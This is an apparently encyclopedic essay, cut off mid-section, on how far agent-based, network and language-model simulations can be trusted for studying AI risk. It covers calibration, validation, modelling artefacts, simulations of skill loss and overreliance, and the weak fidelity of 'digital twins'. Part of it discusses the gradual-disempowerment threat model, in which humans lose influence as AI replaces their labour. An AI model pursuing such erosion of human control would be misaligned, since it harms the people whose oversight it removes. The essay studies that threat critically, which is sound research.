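# How far to trust agent-based and network models of AI risk

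## What these models are and why they are proposed for AI risk

An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many actors, or agents, follow rules and interact to produce an overall outcome. The agents may stand for people, households, firms, governments or AI systems. In a network model, which is closely related, the outcome depends on which parties are linked, as when bank failures or rumours spread from one to the next. Economists, epidemiologists, ecologists and sociologists have used both kinds for decades. Some researchers who study the dangers of AI now want to use them to model a society in which AI systems carry out much of the work, trade, communication and decision-making.

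### How an agent-based model runs

The economist Thomas Schelling devised one of the earliest agent-based models around 1970, with coins and graph paper, to study why neighbourhoods segregate. In the computer version a grid stands for a city. Each square holds one household or stays empty, and households come in two colours, blue and orange. A run goes like this:

1. The program scatters the households over the grid at random.
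2. Each household looks at the squares around it, eight at most, and works out what share of its neighbours have its own colour.
3. If that share is below a threshold, the household moves to an empty square.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3, round after round, until nobody wants to move.
5. It records the result, for example the average share of same-colour neighbours.

Suppose the threshold is 30%. A blue household with two blue neighbours out of eight has 25% and moves; with three out of eight it has 37.5% and stays. Every move also changes the count for both old and new neighbours, so one departure can leave a contented household below its threshold. NetLogo, a widely used program for building such models, includes a version in which the average share of same-colour neighbours starts at about 50%, because the colours are mixed at random. With the threshold at 30%, the average ends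 at about 70%, according to the model's notes on Modeling Commons, a site where modellers share their work. No rule sets this final share, which results from households responding to one another's moves.

The first scatter and the choice of a new square are both random. They use a random number generator, which starts from a number called the seed. The same seed reproduces the same run exactly, and a different seed gives a different city. Because one run is weak evidence, modellers make hundreds with different seeds and report the spread of results. They also vary the parameters, the numbers that somebody must set before the simulation can run, which here include the threshold, the size of the grid and the proportion of empty squares. A model of an economy may have dozens of parameters, and its rules may be far harder to write down than "move if fewer than 30% of your neighbours are like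 you", but it runs through the same loop.

### How a network model runs

A network model begins with a set of points, called nodes, and the links between them. In a common type, which the sociologist Duncan Watts analysed in 2002, a node changes state once a large enough fraction of its neighbours have done so. For example, if a firm has *k* trading partners and *m* of them have failed, the firm fails too when *m/k* reaches a threshold φ. The modeller makes one node fail, then applies the rule to the others repeatedly until no more fail.

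Suppose five firms form a ring, each trading only with the two beside it, and φ is one half. If one firm fails, its two partners have each lost half of their own partners, so they fail too, and the remaining two firms fail in the next round. If every firm instead trades with all four others, each surviving firm loses only a quarter of its partners after the first failure, and no others fail. Under the same rule and the same shock, changing who trades with whom reduces the number of failures from five to one.

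More links do not always make a system safer. If one failed partner were enough to make a firm fail, the extra links would do harm, because the other four firms would all fail in one round instead of the two it takes in the ring. A modeller therefore has to know both the links and how failure spreads along them. Many simulations combine the two methods, with agents that follow rules and a network that determines which agents interact.

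### Checking a model against the world

Five terms describe what is needed to get from a program that runs to a credible claim, and Schelling's city can illustrate all five.

*Verification* means checking that the program does what its designers intended. A programmer might count empty squares as neighbours by mistake. This would lower every household's share of similar neighbours and make more households move, but the output would still look like a segregated city.

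*Calibration* means choosing parameter values so that the model's output resembles observed data. Suppose a census shows that, on average, 70% of a city resident's neighbours belong to the resident's own group. A modeller tries different thresholds and finds that 30% reproduces this figure. This is weak evidence about what the residents want, because the modeller chose the threshold to produce the match.

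*Validation* means checking a model against the world for its intended purpose. If that purpose is forecasting, the relevant measure is *predictive validity*, which is how closely the model's outputs match outcomes that nobody used to build or fit it. For example, one could test a model fitted to one city's census against that city's next census or a census of another city.

*Actionability* is how far a model's output can properly change a particular decision. A model that contains neither rents nor landlords might forecast the next census well and still be useless to a housing department choosing between rent subsidies and stricter enforcement against landlords who discriminate.

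### What a model can be for

The phrase "for the purpose" matters because many disputes about simulation are about what the simulation was for. Joshua Epstein, a pioneer of agent-based modelling, complains that people assume a model's goal is to predict the future. His *Why Model?* (2008) lists sixteen other goals, including explaining, guiding data collection, discovering new questions and bracketing outcomes within plausible ranges. Even in physics, a theory can explain events without predicting them. Plate tectonics, for example, explains earthquakes but does not let anyone predict the time and place of the next one.

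Epstein also answers people who distrust models altogether. He argues that anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war would unfold is already running an implicit model, with assumptions that nobody has written down or tested for consistency. When such a person asks whether Epstein can validate his model, he replies, "Can you validate yours?" This is a good argument for writing assumptions down, since others can then change them and rerun the program. It does not show that the explicit model is more accurate than the hunch it replaces. It also leaves out the risk that people will trust a simulation more than a hunch merely because it gives figures to one decimal place.

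Four purposes matter most for AI risk, and they differ in the evidence they require.

An *illustration* makes an idea clear through one example. Schelling's model is a good illustration because mild preferences are enough to produce sharp segregation in it, which is a counterexample to the assumption that sharp segregation must come from strong prejudice. The program only needs to run as described to show this. The model does not explain why any actual city is segregated. It leaves out laws, lenders and incomes, and strong prejudice may well have been the cause there.

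*Exploration* maps what a set of rules produces across many settings. Here the modeller would test thresholds from 10% to 80%, change how households choose a new home, add random moves, and try hard to break the pattern. The main dangers are bugs and gaps in coverage. The results describe how the rules behave and can't yet be applied to real cities.

An *explanation* offers a possible causal chain from plausible mechanisms to observed facts. For this purpose, the rules need supporting evidence, such as evidence that households do move for roughly these reasons. The model should still fit the facts after small changes to the set-up, and it is more convincing if it reproduces several observed patterns at once. Even if the fit is good, a different mechanism may have produced the same facts.

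*Prediction* requires a model to match data that the modeller did not know at the time, more than once and accurately enough for the task, with some statement of when the model can be relied on. Setting aside part of a known data set is a weaker test, because a modeller who can see the held-back part can keep adjusting the model until it fits that too. Prediction does not strictly require the right mechanism. For example, chemists used the gas laws long before anyone derived them from the motion of molecules.

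This is why evidence that is enough for one purpose can be too little for another. A modeller usually arrives at an explanation by repeatedly adjusting the program to match one set of events, which fits it to the chance details of those events as well as their causes. Those details will not recur, so the model's next forecast is less accurate. A model built as an illustration is even less reliable for forecasting, since it may hold only for the settings its author showed.

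Readers still treat models built for one purpose as if they served another, and authors sometimes encourage this. *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 study for the Club of Rome, used a simple computer model of population, industry and natural resources to show how delayed feedback could end in collapse. The book warned that its graphs were not exact predictions, but it also said the model was developed enough to be of some use to decision-makers, without making clear what that use was. Much of the public took the curves for forecasts, and critics attacked them as failed forecasts.

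### The case for simulating AI risk

Most safety testing looks at one AI system at a time. A tester sets it tasks and checks whether it deceives, breaks rules or helps with something dangerous. Some harms that worry researchers would not show up in such a test, however well designed.

The leading example is gradual disempowerment. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) recounts that Kulveit and colleagues introduced the term in 2025, in contrast to the sudden loss of control in older accounts of AI catastrophe. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot run without human labour and thought. AI that replaces the labour and thought removes the second reason and weakens the first. Firms that keep their human staff become less competitive than firms that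 replace them, and a state that draws its revenue from AI companies has less need to keep taxpayers content. These changes also reinforce each other, since companies made rich by automation can press for laws that favour more of it. People might eventually lose their influence for good, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

The main question is how strong these feedbacks are compared with whatever pushes back against them, which depends on how institutions act on one another. An agent-based model can represent these interactions, with firms, voters and governments as agents, and the modeller can watch whether human influence gradually disappears or settles at some level. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026), which proposes to evaluate AI systems inside simulated markets, goes further and follows earlier modellers in calling the method necessary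 wherever overall behaviour emerges from many different interacting agents. That seems too strong as an argument for any given simulation, because a model that gets important interactions wrong will mislead, just as one that ignores them will.

Raymond Douglas, who co-wrote the original argument, has asked for this kind of work. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, a list of research projects that followed the paper, Douglas (2025) notes that experiments with hundreds of interacting AI agents are now possible. Douglas wants to know how ideas spread through groups of AI systems, which ideas such groups select for, and how well they escape bad but stable arrangements. Douglas thinks that an empirical grasp of "civilizational dynamics" is close to a precondition for a good outcome after human-level AI, and that much of the early work may lie in finding out which experiments would be useful. Douglas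 also objects that many existing models take property rights as given, and expects that by default such rights will not hold in a way that preserves human influence. A simulation that fixes property rights in its rules therefore assumes an answer to part of the dispute.

The thesis itself is contested. *Why do we need social singularity?* criticises two versions of it, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, by examining the mechanisms they rely on. It finds that scenarios of this kind all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people are displaced. A modeller has to decide whether it would continue, for instance by specifying whether investment in AI falls when displaced workers stop buying. Writing that rule down at least shows where the two sides disagree.

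Other advocates propose these models for testing policy. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, objects to laws that sort AI systems into fixed classes of risk, arguing that firms redesign or relabel products to stay under a threshold and the harm turns up elsewhere. Paz wants regulators to try out rules in agent-based models and other simulations before enacting them, and says the value of this lies "not in prediction" but in revealing unintended consequences. But a regulator who drops a rule because simulated firms evaded it is assuming that real firms would do something similar, which is a prediction, though a conditional and rather loose one.

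The most ambitious plan of this kind is Explore Policy, a project to build a "policy simulation sandbox". In *Decision Engine For Modelling AI in Society*, Kgomo, Huang and colleagues argue that current forecasts offer dates and percentages but little guidance on what to do. A government told that the chance of catastrophe is 1.6%, to use their example, would still not know which conditions would have to line up, or which of them it could change. They propose to test interventions "before reality does" by introducing a measure such as a universal basic income into a simulated society and observing who adapts, who resists and what follows years later. Their first prototype would be a virtual town of 200 to 400 agents based on interviews with real people. They would run it over several simulated years under different levels of inequality and forms of AI ownership. They also plan to check their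 simulations against historical episodes, including an accidental 2005 epidemic in the online game World of Warcraft.

The plan has more than one purpose. Kgomo, Huang and colleagues accept that perfect prediction of social systems may be impossible and aim to reproduce "essential dynamics", which sounds like explanation or exploration. Elsewhere they want outputs to move from predictive to prescriptive use. Their sample results include a society in which unequal access to AI becomes irreversible by year three, and advice to start retraining within three to six months. They say plainly that these results do not come from real simulations, and they list among the risks that people may mistake compelling stories for predictions. Readers could easily make that mistake if a table of such figures were reproduced without the caveat. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) make a more modest claim in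 *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, where they call their own simulation a hypothesis generator rather than a predictor.

### The doubt

Critics doubt that simulations of this kind are reliable enough to support forecasts or decisions. They are hard to calibrate because nobody has data from an AI-saturated society, so modellers must take many parameters from the present one or guess them. Small changes in the guessed numbers or rules may then produce large changes in the result, a complaint that critics also made about CovidSim, the epidemic model that informed British policy in 2020. Validation would normally expose a bad guess, but the outcomes that matter most here lie in the future, and some of them would come too late for anyone to correct the model. Even if a model does fairly well on calibration, sensitivity and validation, the question remains whether its output should change what a particular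 laboratory or government does, since decision-makers could also act on simpler forecasts, on expert judgement, or on precautions that make sense under almost any forecast.

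## Writing the agents' rules without building in the answer

Schelling's households follow one rule, which a reader can check by eye. A model of AI's effects on society needs rules for harder things, such as when people hand work to a machine, how far they trust it and how they react to what colleagues do. The modeller usually starts with a belief about such behaviour in ordinary words and has to turn it into arithmetic, which can be done in many ways. The choice among them can determine the model's result.

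### From a belief to a rule

According to the theory of planned behaviour, a standard one in psychology, people act on intentions, which depend on their attitudes, the expectations of those around them and whether they feel able to act. In *One Theory*, Muelder and Filatova (2018) coded this theory in three ways within one model of 5,800 Dutch homeowners deciding whether to install solar panels. They adapted two of the codings from published models.

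The versions differ mainly in how they use income, which represents the feeling of being able to act. In the first, income sets the odds that a household considers panels. In the second, a household considers panels only if its income compares well with a score for how fast they pay for themselves, and it then buys if their overall appeal passes a fixed threshold. In the third, income is one item in the overall score, so enthusiasm can make up for a lack of money. All three are defensible readings of the theory and used the same data, yet their outcomes differed in kind as well as in size. Describing a model as one that "follows the theory of planned behaviour" is therefore not enough to specify what its agents do.

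### How the conclusion gets in

Suppose a modeller wants to know whether cooperation would emerge among AI systems that trade with one another. The simulated systems learn by trial and error, and the modeller rewards them with a bonus for cooperating. They learn to cooperate, and the modeller reports that cooperation emerged, but the run shows only that the agents learn to cooperate when they are rewarded for it.

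Few people would knowingly build the answer into their agents' rules. More often it enters through a detail that looks too small to matter. Edmonds and Hales (2003), in *Replication, Replication and Replication*, found such a detail when they rebuilt a well-known model that Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod had published in *Nature* in 2001. Each of the model's 100 agents has a tag, a number between 0 and 1, and a tolerance. When it meets another agent, it donates if the difference between their tags is less than or equal to its tolerance. A donation lowers the giver's score by 0.1 and raises the receiver's by 1. Agents with higher scores leave more offspring, which inherit both their tag and their tolerance. With three meetings per agent in each generation, about 74% of meetings led to a donation. Riolo and colleagues concluded that helping others with similar tags can establish cooperation even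 if nobody returns a favour.

Edmonds and Hales changed "less than or equal to" to "less than" in the donation rule, and donations fell to zero at every setting they tried. Under the original rule, even an agent with zero tolerance must donate to anyone with an identical tag. Most offspring inherit their parent's tag exactly, so agents could not refuse their own clones. They also added slight random noise to inherited tags, which made relatives similar but not identical. With three meetings per generation, the donation rate fell from about 74% to about 5% or less, and it stayed below 16% even with more meetings. The noise should have made little difference if similarity had been the cause. Edmonds and Hales restated the finding much more narrowly, as one about compulsory giving within groups of exact copies.

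*Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling* (Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes errors from artefacts. An error is a mismatch between what the program does and what the modeller thinks it does. An artefact is a result that comes from an incidental assumption the modeller took to be harmless, as with the clones. Verification can catch errors but miss artefacts, because the program may be doing exactly what its designer intended.

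One practical check for artefacts is to remove or reverse the rules one at a time:

1. Write down the main result and every rule, including the order of moves, the starting values and what happens in a tie.
2. Before running anything, guess what each rule contributes.
3. Switch off one rule, leave the rest alone and rerun the model with the same seeds.
4. If the rule has a direction, reverse it. For example, if using AI wears skills down, let it build them up.
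5. Restore the rule and go on to the next.

If a result disappears when one rule is removed, it may still be true of the world, but the case for it is no stronger than the evidence for that rule. Removing rules one at a time misses cases where either of two rules is enough to produce the result, so a careful modeller also removes some rules in pairs.

Ties belong on the list because Edmonds and Hales also found that how a program handles them can change its results. With two meetings per generation, their first rebuild gave a donation rate of 43%, while the published rate was 4%. They traced the difference to what the program did when two agents with equal scores competed to reproduce.

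### A simulation of lost skill

Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, simulated people who use AI at work. They wanted to test four measures of whether the AI strengthens its users' thinking or replaces it. Their NetLogo program has 1,000 agents, each with six skills scored from 0 to 1, and four rules do most of the work:

- Depending on the experiment, agents start out using AI for all tasks, for half of them or for none. Use builds up a dependency that makes further use more likely.
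- A task done alone closes up to 5% of the gap between an agent's present skill and full mastery. With AI the figure is 0.105%, so learning is nearly 48 times slower.
- Repeated AI use also wears skills down, at a rate the modellers call atrophy.
- The output of a task done with AI is roughly equal to the AI's own reliability, which is a fixed number.

Di Santi and Florida took the mechanisms from research on automation bias and on the mental effects of relying on external aids, but they did not base these rates on measurements of people. They say they are not estimating how fast real people lose skills, and they describe the model's validity as "structural and diagnostic rather than predictive".

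Their main result concerns collaborative gain. If *Q*<sub>H</sub> is the performance of the person alone, *Q*<sub>A</sub> that of the AI alone and *Q*<sub>HA</sub> that of the two together, then

gain = (*Q*<sub>HA</sub> − max(*Q*<sub>H</sub>, *Q*<sub>A</sub>)) / max(*Q*<sub>H</sub>, *Q*<sub>A</sub>).

If a person scores 0.70, an AI scores 0.80 and the pair scores 0.92, the gain is 0.15. In the simulation the gain was never positive. For agents who mixed AI use with working alone, it ranged from −0.083 to −0.006 across three settings. In one of those settings, removing atrophy raised it only from −0.028 to −0.021. Di Santi and Florida then tried 2,640 more combinations of parameters and still found no positive gain, even though some combinations had negative atrophy, which meant that using AI built skill.

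This follows from the fourth rule. If assisted work scores *Q*<sub>A</sub> and unassisted work scores *Q*<sub>H</sub>, a population that does a share *u* of its work with AI scores *uQ*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *u*)*Q*<sub>H</sub>. This weighted average can't exceed the larger of the two scores, whatever the atrophy rate. Di Santi and Florida recognized this problem and called it a structural ceiling. They then changed the assisted score to *Q*<sub>A</sub> + α*Q*<sub>H</sub>*Q*<sub>A</sub>, which adds a bonus for skill the person has kept, and 556 of 1,215 runs showed a positive gain. Those gains are also nearly built into the rules, because the new term makes assisted work better than the AI's work alone.

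They conclude that AI amplifies human thinking only where the person's remaining skill contributes to the joint result. In the model this is true almost by definition. Finding out whether real users contribute anything requires experiments, and the meta-analysis they cite is better evidence on this than the simulation. It found that people paired with AI often do no better than whichever of the two performs better alone.

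Two of the results are harder to predict from the rules. First, no gain appeared when the AI's reliability was 0.9. Di Santi and Florida explain that a strong AI is hard to beat, but by their formula the proportional gain on an assisted task is α*Q*<sub>H</sub> whenever the AI is the better of the two, however reliable it is. Something else in the program, perhaps a cap on scores at 1, must be responsible. Second, the measure they designed to detect skill loss, which is the change in unaided performance over time, averaged −0.0004 for agents who delegated everything and ended with almost no skill, with a standard deviation of 0.0039 across seeds. Presumably their skill had already stopped falling before the final period, when the program measured the change. If used on real workers, this measure may detect a decline only while the decline is under way.

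### A simulation of unchecked answers

In the second model, other people's behaviour matters more. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, asks when a whole population stops checking what AI produces. The rules are these:

- In each of 100 rounds, 400 agents face a task. Each solves it alone, accepts the AI's answer unchecked or verifies the answer.
- Each agent estimates the pay-off *U* of every option, including the effort, and picks an option with probability proportional to *e*<sup>θ*U*</sup>. With θ = 10, it usually takes the best one.
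- Verifying reveals how good the AI's answer was. Accepting it unchecked gives the agent a weaker and over-optimistic signal.
- Agents also learn from their neighbours' experiences.
- Under "social proof", accepting unchecked earns a bonus of *s* times the share of neighbours who did so in the previous round.

Biswas did not fit these rules to data. As a plausibility check, the model does reproduce two known patterns. Its agents trust a poor AI less after catching its mistakes and trust a good one more with experience. Biswas calls the model "a theoretical tool for isolating mechanisms" and presents its policy lessons as hypotheses to test.

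The most striking result is that, with a poor AI and hard tasks, raising *s* from 0 to 0.6 cuts the share of agents who verify from 29% to 0.2%. The last rule determines the direction of this effect and much of its size. If all of an agent's neighbours accept without checking and *s* is 0.6, the bonus multiplies the odds of accepting rather than verifying by *e*<sup>6</sup>, or about 400. The run can't show whether colleagues' habits influence real people nearly this strongly.

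Biswas also finds that connecting agents to one another does not by itself change average reliance. This follows mathematically from averaging: if agents with trust levels of 0.4 and 0.8 each move halfway towards the other, both end at 0.6 and the mean stays at 0.6. Biswas makes clear that the result holds only if agents' influence is uncorrelated with their trust. When the best-connected agents started out wary and passed on their beliefs directly, average trust fell from 0.530 to 0.455.

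The third claim is the most likely to reach a policy document. Biswas compared three remedies, starting from a population with *s* = 0.3, and concluded that it works better to change what users see others do than to make checking easier. "Regret" in the table is the pay-off that agents lose by not choosing the best option.

| Remedy | Change in pay-offs | Share verifying | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
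| None | none | 4% | 0.22 |
| Make others' checking visible | bonus of up to 1.0 for verifying | 100% | 0.07 |
| Dampen social proof | bonus for accepting cut from 0.3 to 0.18 at most | 17% | 0.20 |
| Make checking cheaper | cost of verifying cut by up to 0.15 | 12% | 0.24 |

Biswas tests the remedies at very different strengths. The visibility bonus can add up to 1.0 to the pay-off from verifying, while easier checking adds about 0.11 on a typical hard task. Biswas notes that a weaker visibility bonus brings only partial recovery. A fair comparison would give each remedy the same effect on pay-offs or, better, the same cost to whoever has to carry it out. Until someone runs that comparison, the ranking depends largely on the strengths Biswas chose.

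The most informative result is that the full simulation showed no hysteresis, which is when a population's final state depends on where it started. Biswas first analysed a simplified version with identical agents and two options. There, the population can have two stable states, one careful and one careless, if θ*s* exceeds 4 and the advantage of being careful falls within a certain band. For *s* = 0.6, the band runs from about 0.26 to 0.34 at θ = 10 and from about 0.13 to 0.47 at θ = 30. In the full simulation, however, populations that started out trusting and populations that started out distrustful ended in the same place at every value of *s*, even with θ = 30. Biswas attributes this to differences between agents, to chance and to the way the advantage of care shifts as agents learn.

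A population with two stable states could stay careless after the original cause had gone, whereas one with a smooth response should recover. Biswas expects real overreliance to build gradually, which would make it harder to notice. The abstract nevertheless describes social proof that "tips the population into collective overreliance", which would mislead anyone who read only the abstract.

### The defence of deduction

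Everything a program produces follows from its rules, inputs and random numbers, just as every theorem follows from its axioms, so "it was all in the assumptions" can't be a sufficient objection. Defenders of simulation reply that working out consequences is useful when people could not have seen them unaided. The missing hysteresis supports them, since the simplified mathematics suggested there would be hysteresis, but the structural ceiling does not, since anyone could have found it by writing down the average, without any of the 2,640 runs. A modeller can check whether a result was foreseeable by showing a few colleagues the rules and asking them to predict the outcome.

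A surprising result can still be an artefact, as the one about tags and tolerance was. A derived consequence deserves attention if informed people did not expect it and it still holds after the modeller removes or reverses the rules that nobody has evidence for. Even then it is conditional, so the next step is to measure what it depends on. Biswas proposes such measurements, including how often real users verify AI answers and how this changes with what they see their peers do.

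### Does irreducibility rule out prediction?

Some sceptics think forecasting would be impossible even with perfect rules. They often cite Conway's Game of Life, in which every square of a grid is alive or dead. A live square survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead square comes to life if exactly three are. In general, there is no faster way to find the exact pattern after a million steps than to compute every step, a property known as computational irreducibility. If there is no shortcut for a world this simple, they argue, nobody can foresee the future of a society without a computer about as large as the society.

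The premise is correct, but it concerns exact patterns. Cornu and Hilhorst (2018), in *Density decay and growth of correlations in the Game of Life*, started tens of thousands of grids at random with 30% of squares alive and let them settle. On large grids, the share alive at the end averaged 2.872%, with an uncertainty of 0.001 percentage points. According to *A Two-Player Game of Life*, the final share is nearly the same for any starting share between about 15% and 70%. So without running a large new grid, a forecaster can predict roughly what share of its squares will end up alive, but not which ones.

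That forecast depends on having watched other grids. Although the final share is regular, the simplest way of deriving it from the rules fails, as Reia and Kinouchi (2014) show in *Conway's game of life is a near-critical metastable state in the multiverse*. Treating each square's neighbours as a random sample of the grid gives a final share of 37%, about thirteen times the actual figure, because in the real game empty regions form and spread. The calculation worked when they gave each square eight new random neighbours at every step.

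Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, studied the question more generally, using the 256 simplest one-dimensional relatives of the Game of Life. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, kept only a summary of each block and looked for a new rule that would predict the summaries correctly. They succeeded for 240 of the 256. One of these, rule 146, produces patterns that look random, but a record of only whether all three cells in each block are "on" follows a very simple rule.

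*Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) is too optimistic in concluding that prediction may depend simply on finding the right level of description. Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 rules with proven irreducibility, and the predictable summary that Israeli and Goldenfeld found for it tracks a pattern that can occur only at the start. The summary therefore predicts only that the pattern will be gone after one step, a result they themselves call trivial. In some other systems, large-scale description fails altogether. *More Really is Different* (2008) contains a proof that, for an infinite grid of interacting magnets, no general procedure can compute many of the large-scale properties from the interactions. Societies are finite, so the proof does not apply to them directly, but it shows that moving to a larger scale does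 not guarantee predictability.

Irreducibility therefore rules out forecasting exactly which firm fails in which month, unless someone can run the true rules from the true starting point. It leaves open whether unemployment or the share of decisions made by AI can be forecast. The more serious obstacle is that nobody knows the rules of an AI-saturated society or has yet watched one run its course, whereas Cornu and Hilhorst knew their rules exactly and could watch thousands of grids.

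### What counts as an agent

Before writing any rules, the modeller has to decide what they apply to. In both reliance models, the agents are a fixed number of people and the AI is a tool of fixed quality. Biswas lists the fixed quality as a limitation. This setup may be adequate for office workers using an assistant over a few months. It fits less well if AI systems themselves trade, negotiate and manage, because programs, unlike people, can be copied overnight. Ten thousand copies of one system might count as ten thousand agents, because each has its own task and information, or as one, because they share the same weaknesses and may all make the same mistake at once.

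The choice can reverse a result. In the earlier example, five firms all traded with one another, each failed once half of its partners had failed, and a single failure did not spread. Suppose two of the firms have handed their decisions to copies of the same AI system, and one bad input ruins both. Each of the other three has then lost two of its four partners, so they fail too. A modeller who counts five independent decision-makers will test one failure at a time and call the network safe, although it has only four decision-makers and one of them can make all five firms fail.

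*Hierarchical Agency*, a dialogue about agents made up of other agents, discusses corporations composed of departments and states composed of bureaucracies, with individual people at the bottom. Modellers have long treated a firm as one agent that seeks profit, and this often works well enough. But as AI systems replace a firm's staff, a rule that economists estimated from firms run by people may stop holding, and a model with the firm as its smallest unit can't represent the change. This is a serious omission for anyone studying gradual disempowerment, because the replacement of people inside institutions is what they are studying.

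A modeller can let agents copy themselves, merge and split during a run, but must then write rules for when they do so, with little evidence to base them on. An easier precaution is to vary what counts as an agent, as with any other rule, for instance by running the model once with each copy as a separate agent and once with all copies of a system as a single agent. Replacing the written rules with a language model does not remove the problem, because someone must still decide how many agents there are and what each one includes.

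## Using language models as the simulated actors

In a growing number of simulations, the modeller describes each agent in ordinary words instead of writing decision rules for it. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, then determines what the agent does. The virtual town that Kgomo, Huang and colleagues want to build from interviews would probably work this way.

### How a language-model agent works

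Take an office worker who must decide whether to check an AI's answer, as in Biswas's simulation. With a language model making the choice, a round looks roughly like this:

1. The modeller has written a *persona*, for example "Maria, 52, a careful accountant who is behind on her deadlines".
2. The program keeps a *memory*, a log of what has happened to Maria so far. Since the whole log soon grows too long, the program picks out the entries that seem relevant or has the language model summarise them.
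3. The program joins the persona, the memories, the task and a list of permitted actions into one text, the *prompt*, and sends it to the language model.
4. The language model replies in words, and the program extracts an *action* from the reply, such as "accept without checking".
5. Ordinary code works out the consequences, for instance an error that costs Maria two hours, and adds them to her memory and to those of colleagues who noticed.

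Park and colleagues made the method famous in 2023 with a simulated town of 25 agents that kept daily routines, formed relationships and made plans. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, a critical review of the field by Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), reports that at least one platform now runs more than 10,000 agents.

Biswas had to choose a number for how strongly agents copy their neighbours. Language models are appealing as agents because they make that choice unnecessary. They have learned from an enormous amount of text in which people describe what they and others do, and they can react to situations the modeller never thought of.

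But Maria still copies her colleagues to some degree, and the modeller can only find out how much by running her many times with different colleagues. With a written rule, the modeller could set her conformity to zero and rerun the simulation. With a language model, the closest substitute is to add "you don't care what your colleagues do" to the persona and see whether the model complies. The modeller also still writes much else by hand, including who can see whom, which actions exist and the consequences of an error.

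### Stand-ins for people and stand-ins for AI systems

Maria represents a person, so a simulation that uses her needs evidence that language models choose as people do. Other language-model agents represent AI systems, such as a purchasing program that haggles with other companies' programs. Whether the simulated agent resembles the real one is then much less of a problem, because the real purchasing program may run on the same language model. Economists never had this advantage when they simulated households.

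A simulation of a society with many AI systems may need language models to stand in for both people and AI systems. Evidence that they work for one purpose does not carry over to the other. If a group of language-model agents learns to cooperate, this may be evidence about how groups of AI systems behave but not about how groups of people do.

### How well the agents stand in for people

Most of the evidence here comes from surveys, because researchers can ask a person and a simulated person the same question and compare their answers. Many of these studies use *digital twins*, which are language models given information about a real person and asked to answer as that person would.

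Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, tested such twins for the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, against high-quality polls of real people. The twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. They also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look almost universal (chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*).

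Both of these errors could come from a single fault, in which every twin gives its group's most common answer. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another favour a policy. The twins would show 100% support in the first group and 0% in the second. On a question where 70% of both groups say yes, all the twins would say yes.

The survey firm Verasight has measured the errors, though it sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the outcome. After three discouraging studies, it built the strongest synthetic poll it could. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports an error of about 2 percentage points on familiar questions and up to 12.8 points on newer ones. Language models have probably been trained on many polls that ask the familiar questions, which would explain the difference. Nearly all questions about life in an AI-saturated society are new. In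 Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, synthetic data for 14 races missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points (a root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight), while averages of ordinary polls from the same day missed by 6.4.

Advocates most often cite a result from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), for which Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. They report that the resulting agents matched people's answers to a standard social survey 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. This score reasonably allows for people's inconsistency, but it is therefore higher than the share of answers the agents got right. If people repeat 80% of their answers, for example, agents with this score get 68%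 right.

An agent can also match people well just by knowing what most of them say. If 70% of people answer yes to a question, an agent that always says yes will be right 70% of the time without knowing anything about the individuals. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compares people with their twins in 19 studies whose analysis the researchers had fixed in advance. Across people, the correlation between a twin's answer and the real person's averaged only about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The twins drew on each person's answers to hundreds of earlier questions, but were only modestly more accurate than the same language model with no personal information. Because these twins were based on questionnaires, the study does not directly refute the work with interviews, but it suggests that detailed personal data add less than one might expect. Gupta (2026),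 in *AI agents aren't ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports that twins still do not replicate the views of the people they represent.

Language models do better at forecasting averages. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, is sceptical of simulated respondents but calls the models excellent at prediction. Recht points to work by Eva Vivalt in which language models forecast the results of randomized trials published in 2026 with surprising accuracy, and also lists a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues on predicting social science experiments. Recht is puzzled that simulated answers can match a category of people on average yet show no diversity within it, as if all middle-aged computer science professors with blogs held the same opinions.

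Too little variation among agents may not matter for a forecast of an average, but it can decide the outcome of a simulation. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed why in 1978. Suppose each of 100 workers will start using an AI tool once a certain number of colleagues have, and that number is different for each worker, from 0 to 99. The worker who needs no colleagues starts, which brings in the second, then the third, until all 100 use the tool. If the workers are replaced with 100 agents who all have the average threshold, about 50, nobody starts. The simulation then predicts no adoption, even though its agents match the average worker.

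Few simulations are tested in a way that would reveal such a fault. Larooij and Törnberg, who reviewed the field in 2025, found that many studies relied only on someone judging the agents believable. The underlying mistake is to treat human-sounding language as evidence of human-like decisions, which Taillandier and colleagues call the "fluency fallacy". In one experiment they cite, people who chatted with both a human and GPT-4.5 took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Believability is therefore a weak test of whether Maria would check the AI's answer as often as real accountants do.

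### One persona in three formats

Language-model agents may behave differently depending on whether a rule is described in a paragraph or a table, which makes no difference to how a rule-based agent behaves. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) found this with the Prisoner's Dilemma in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*. In the game, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Each game lasted ten rounds, and they ran every condition 30 times.

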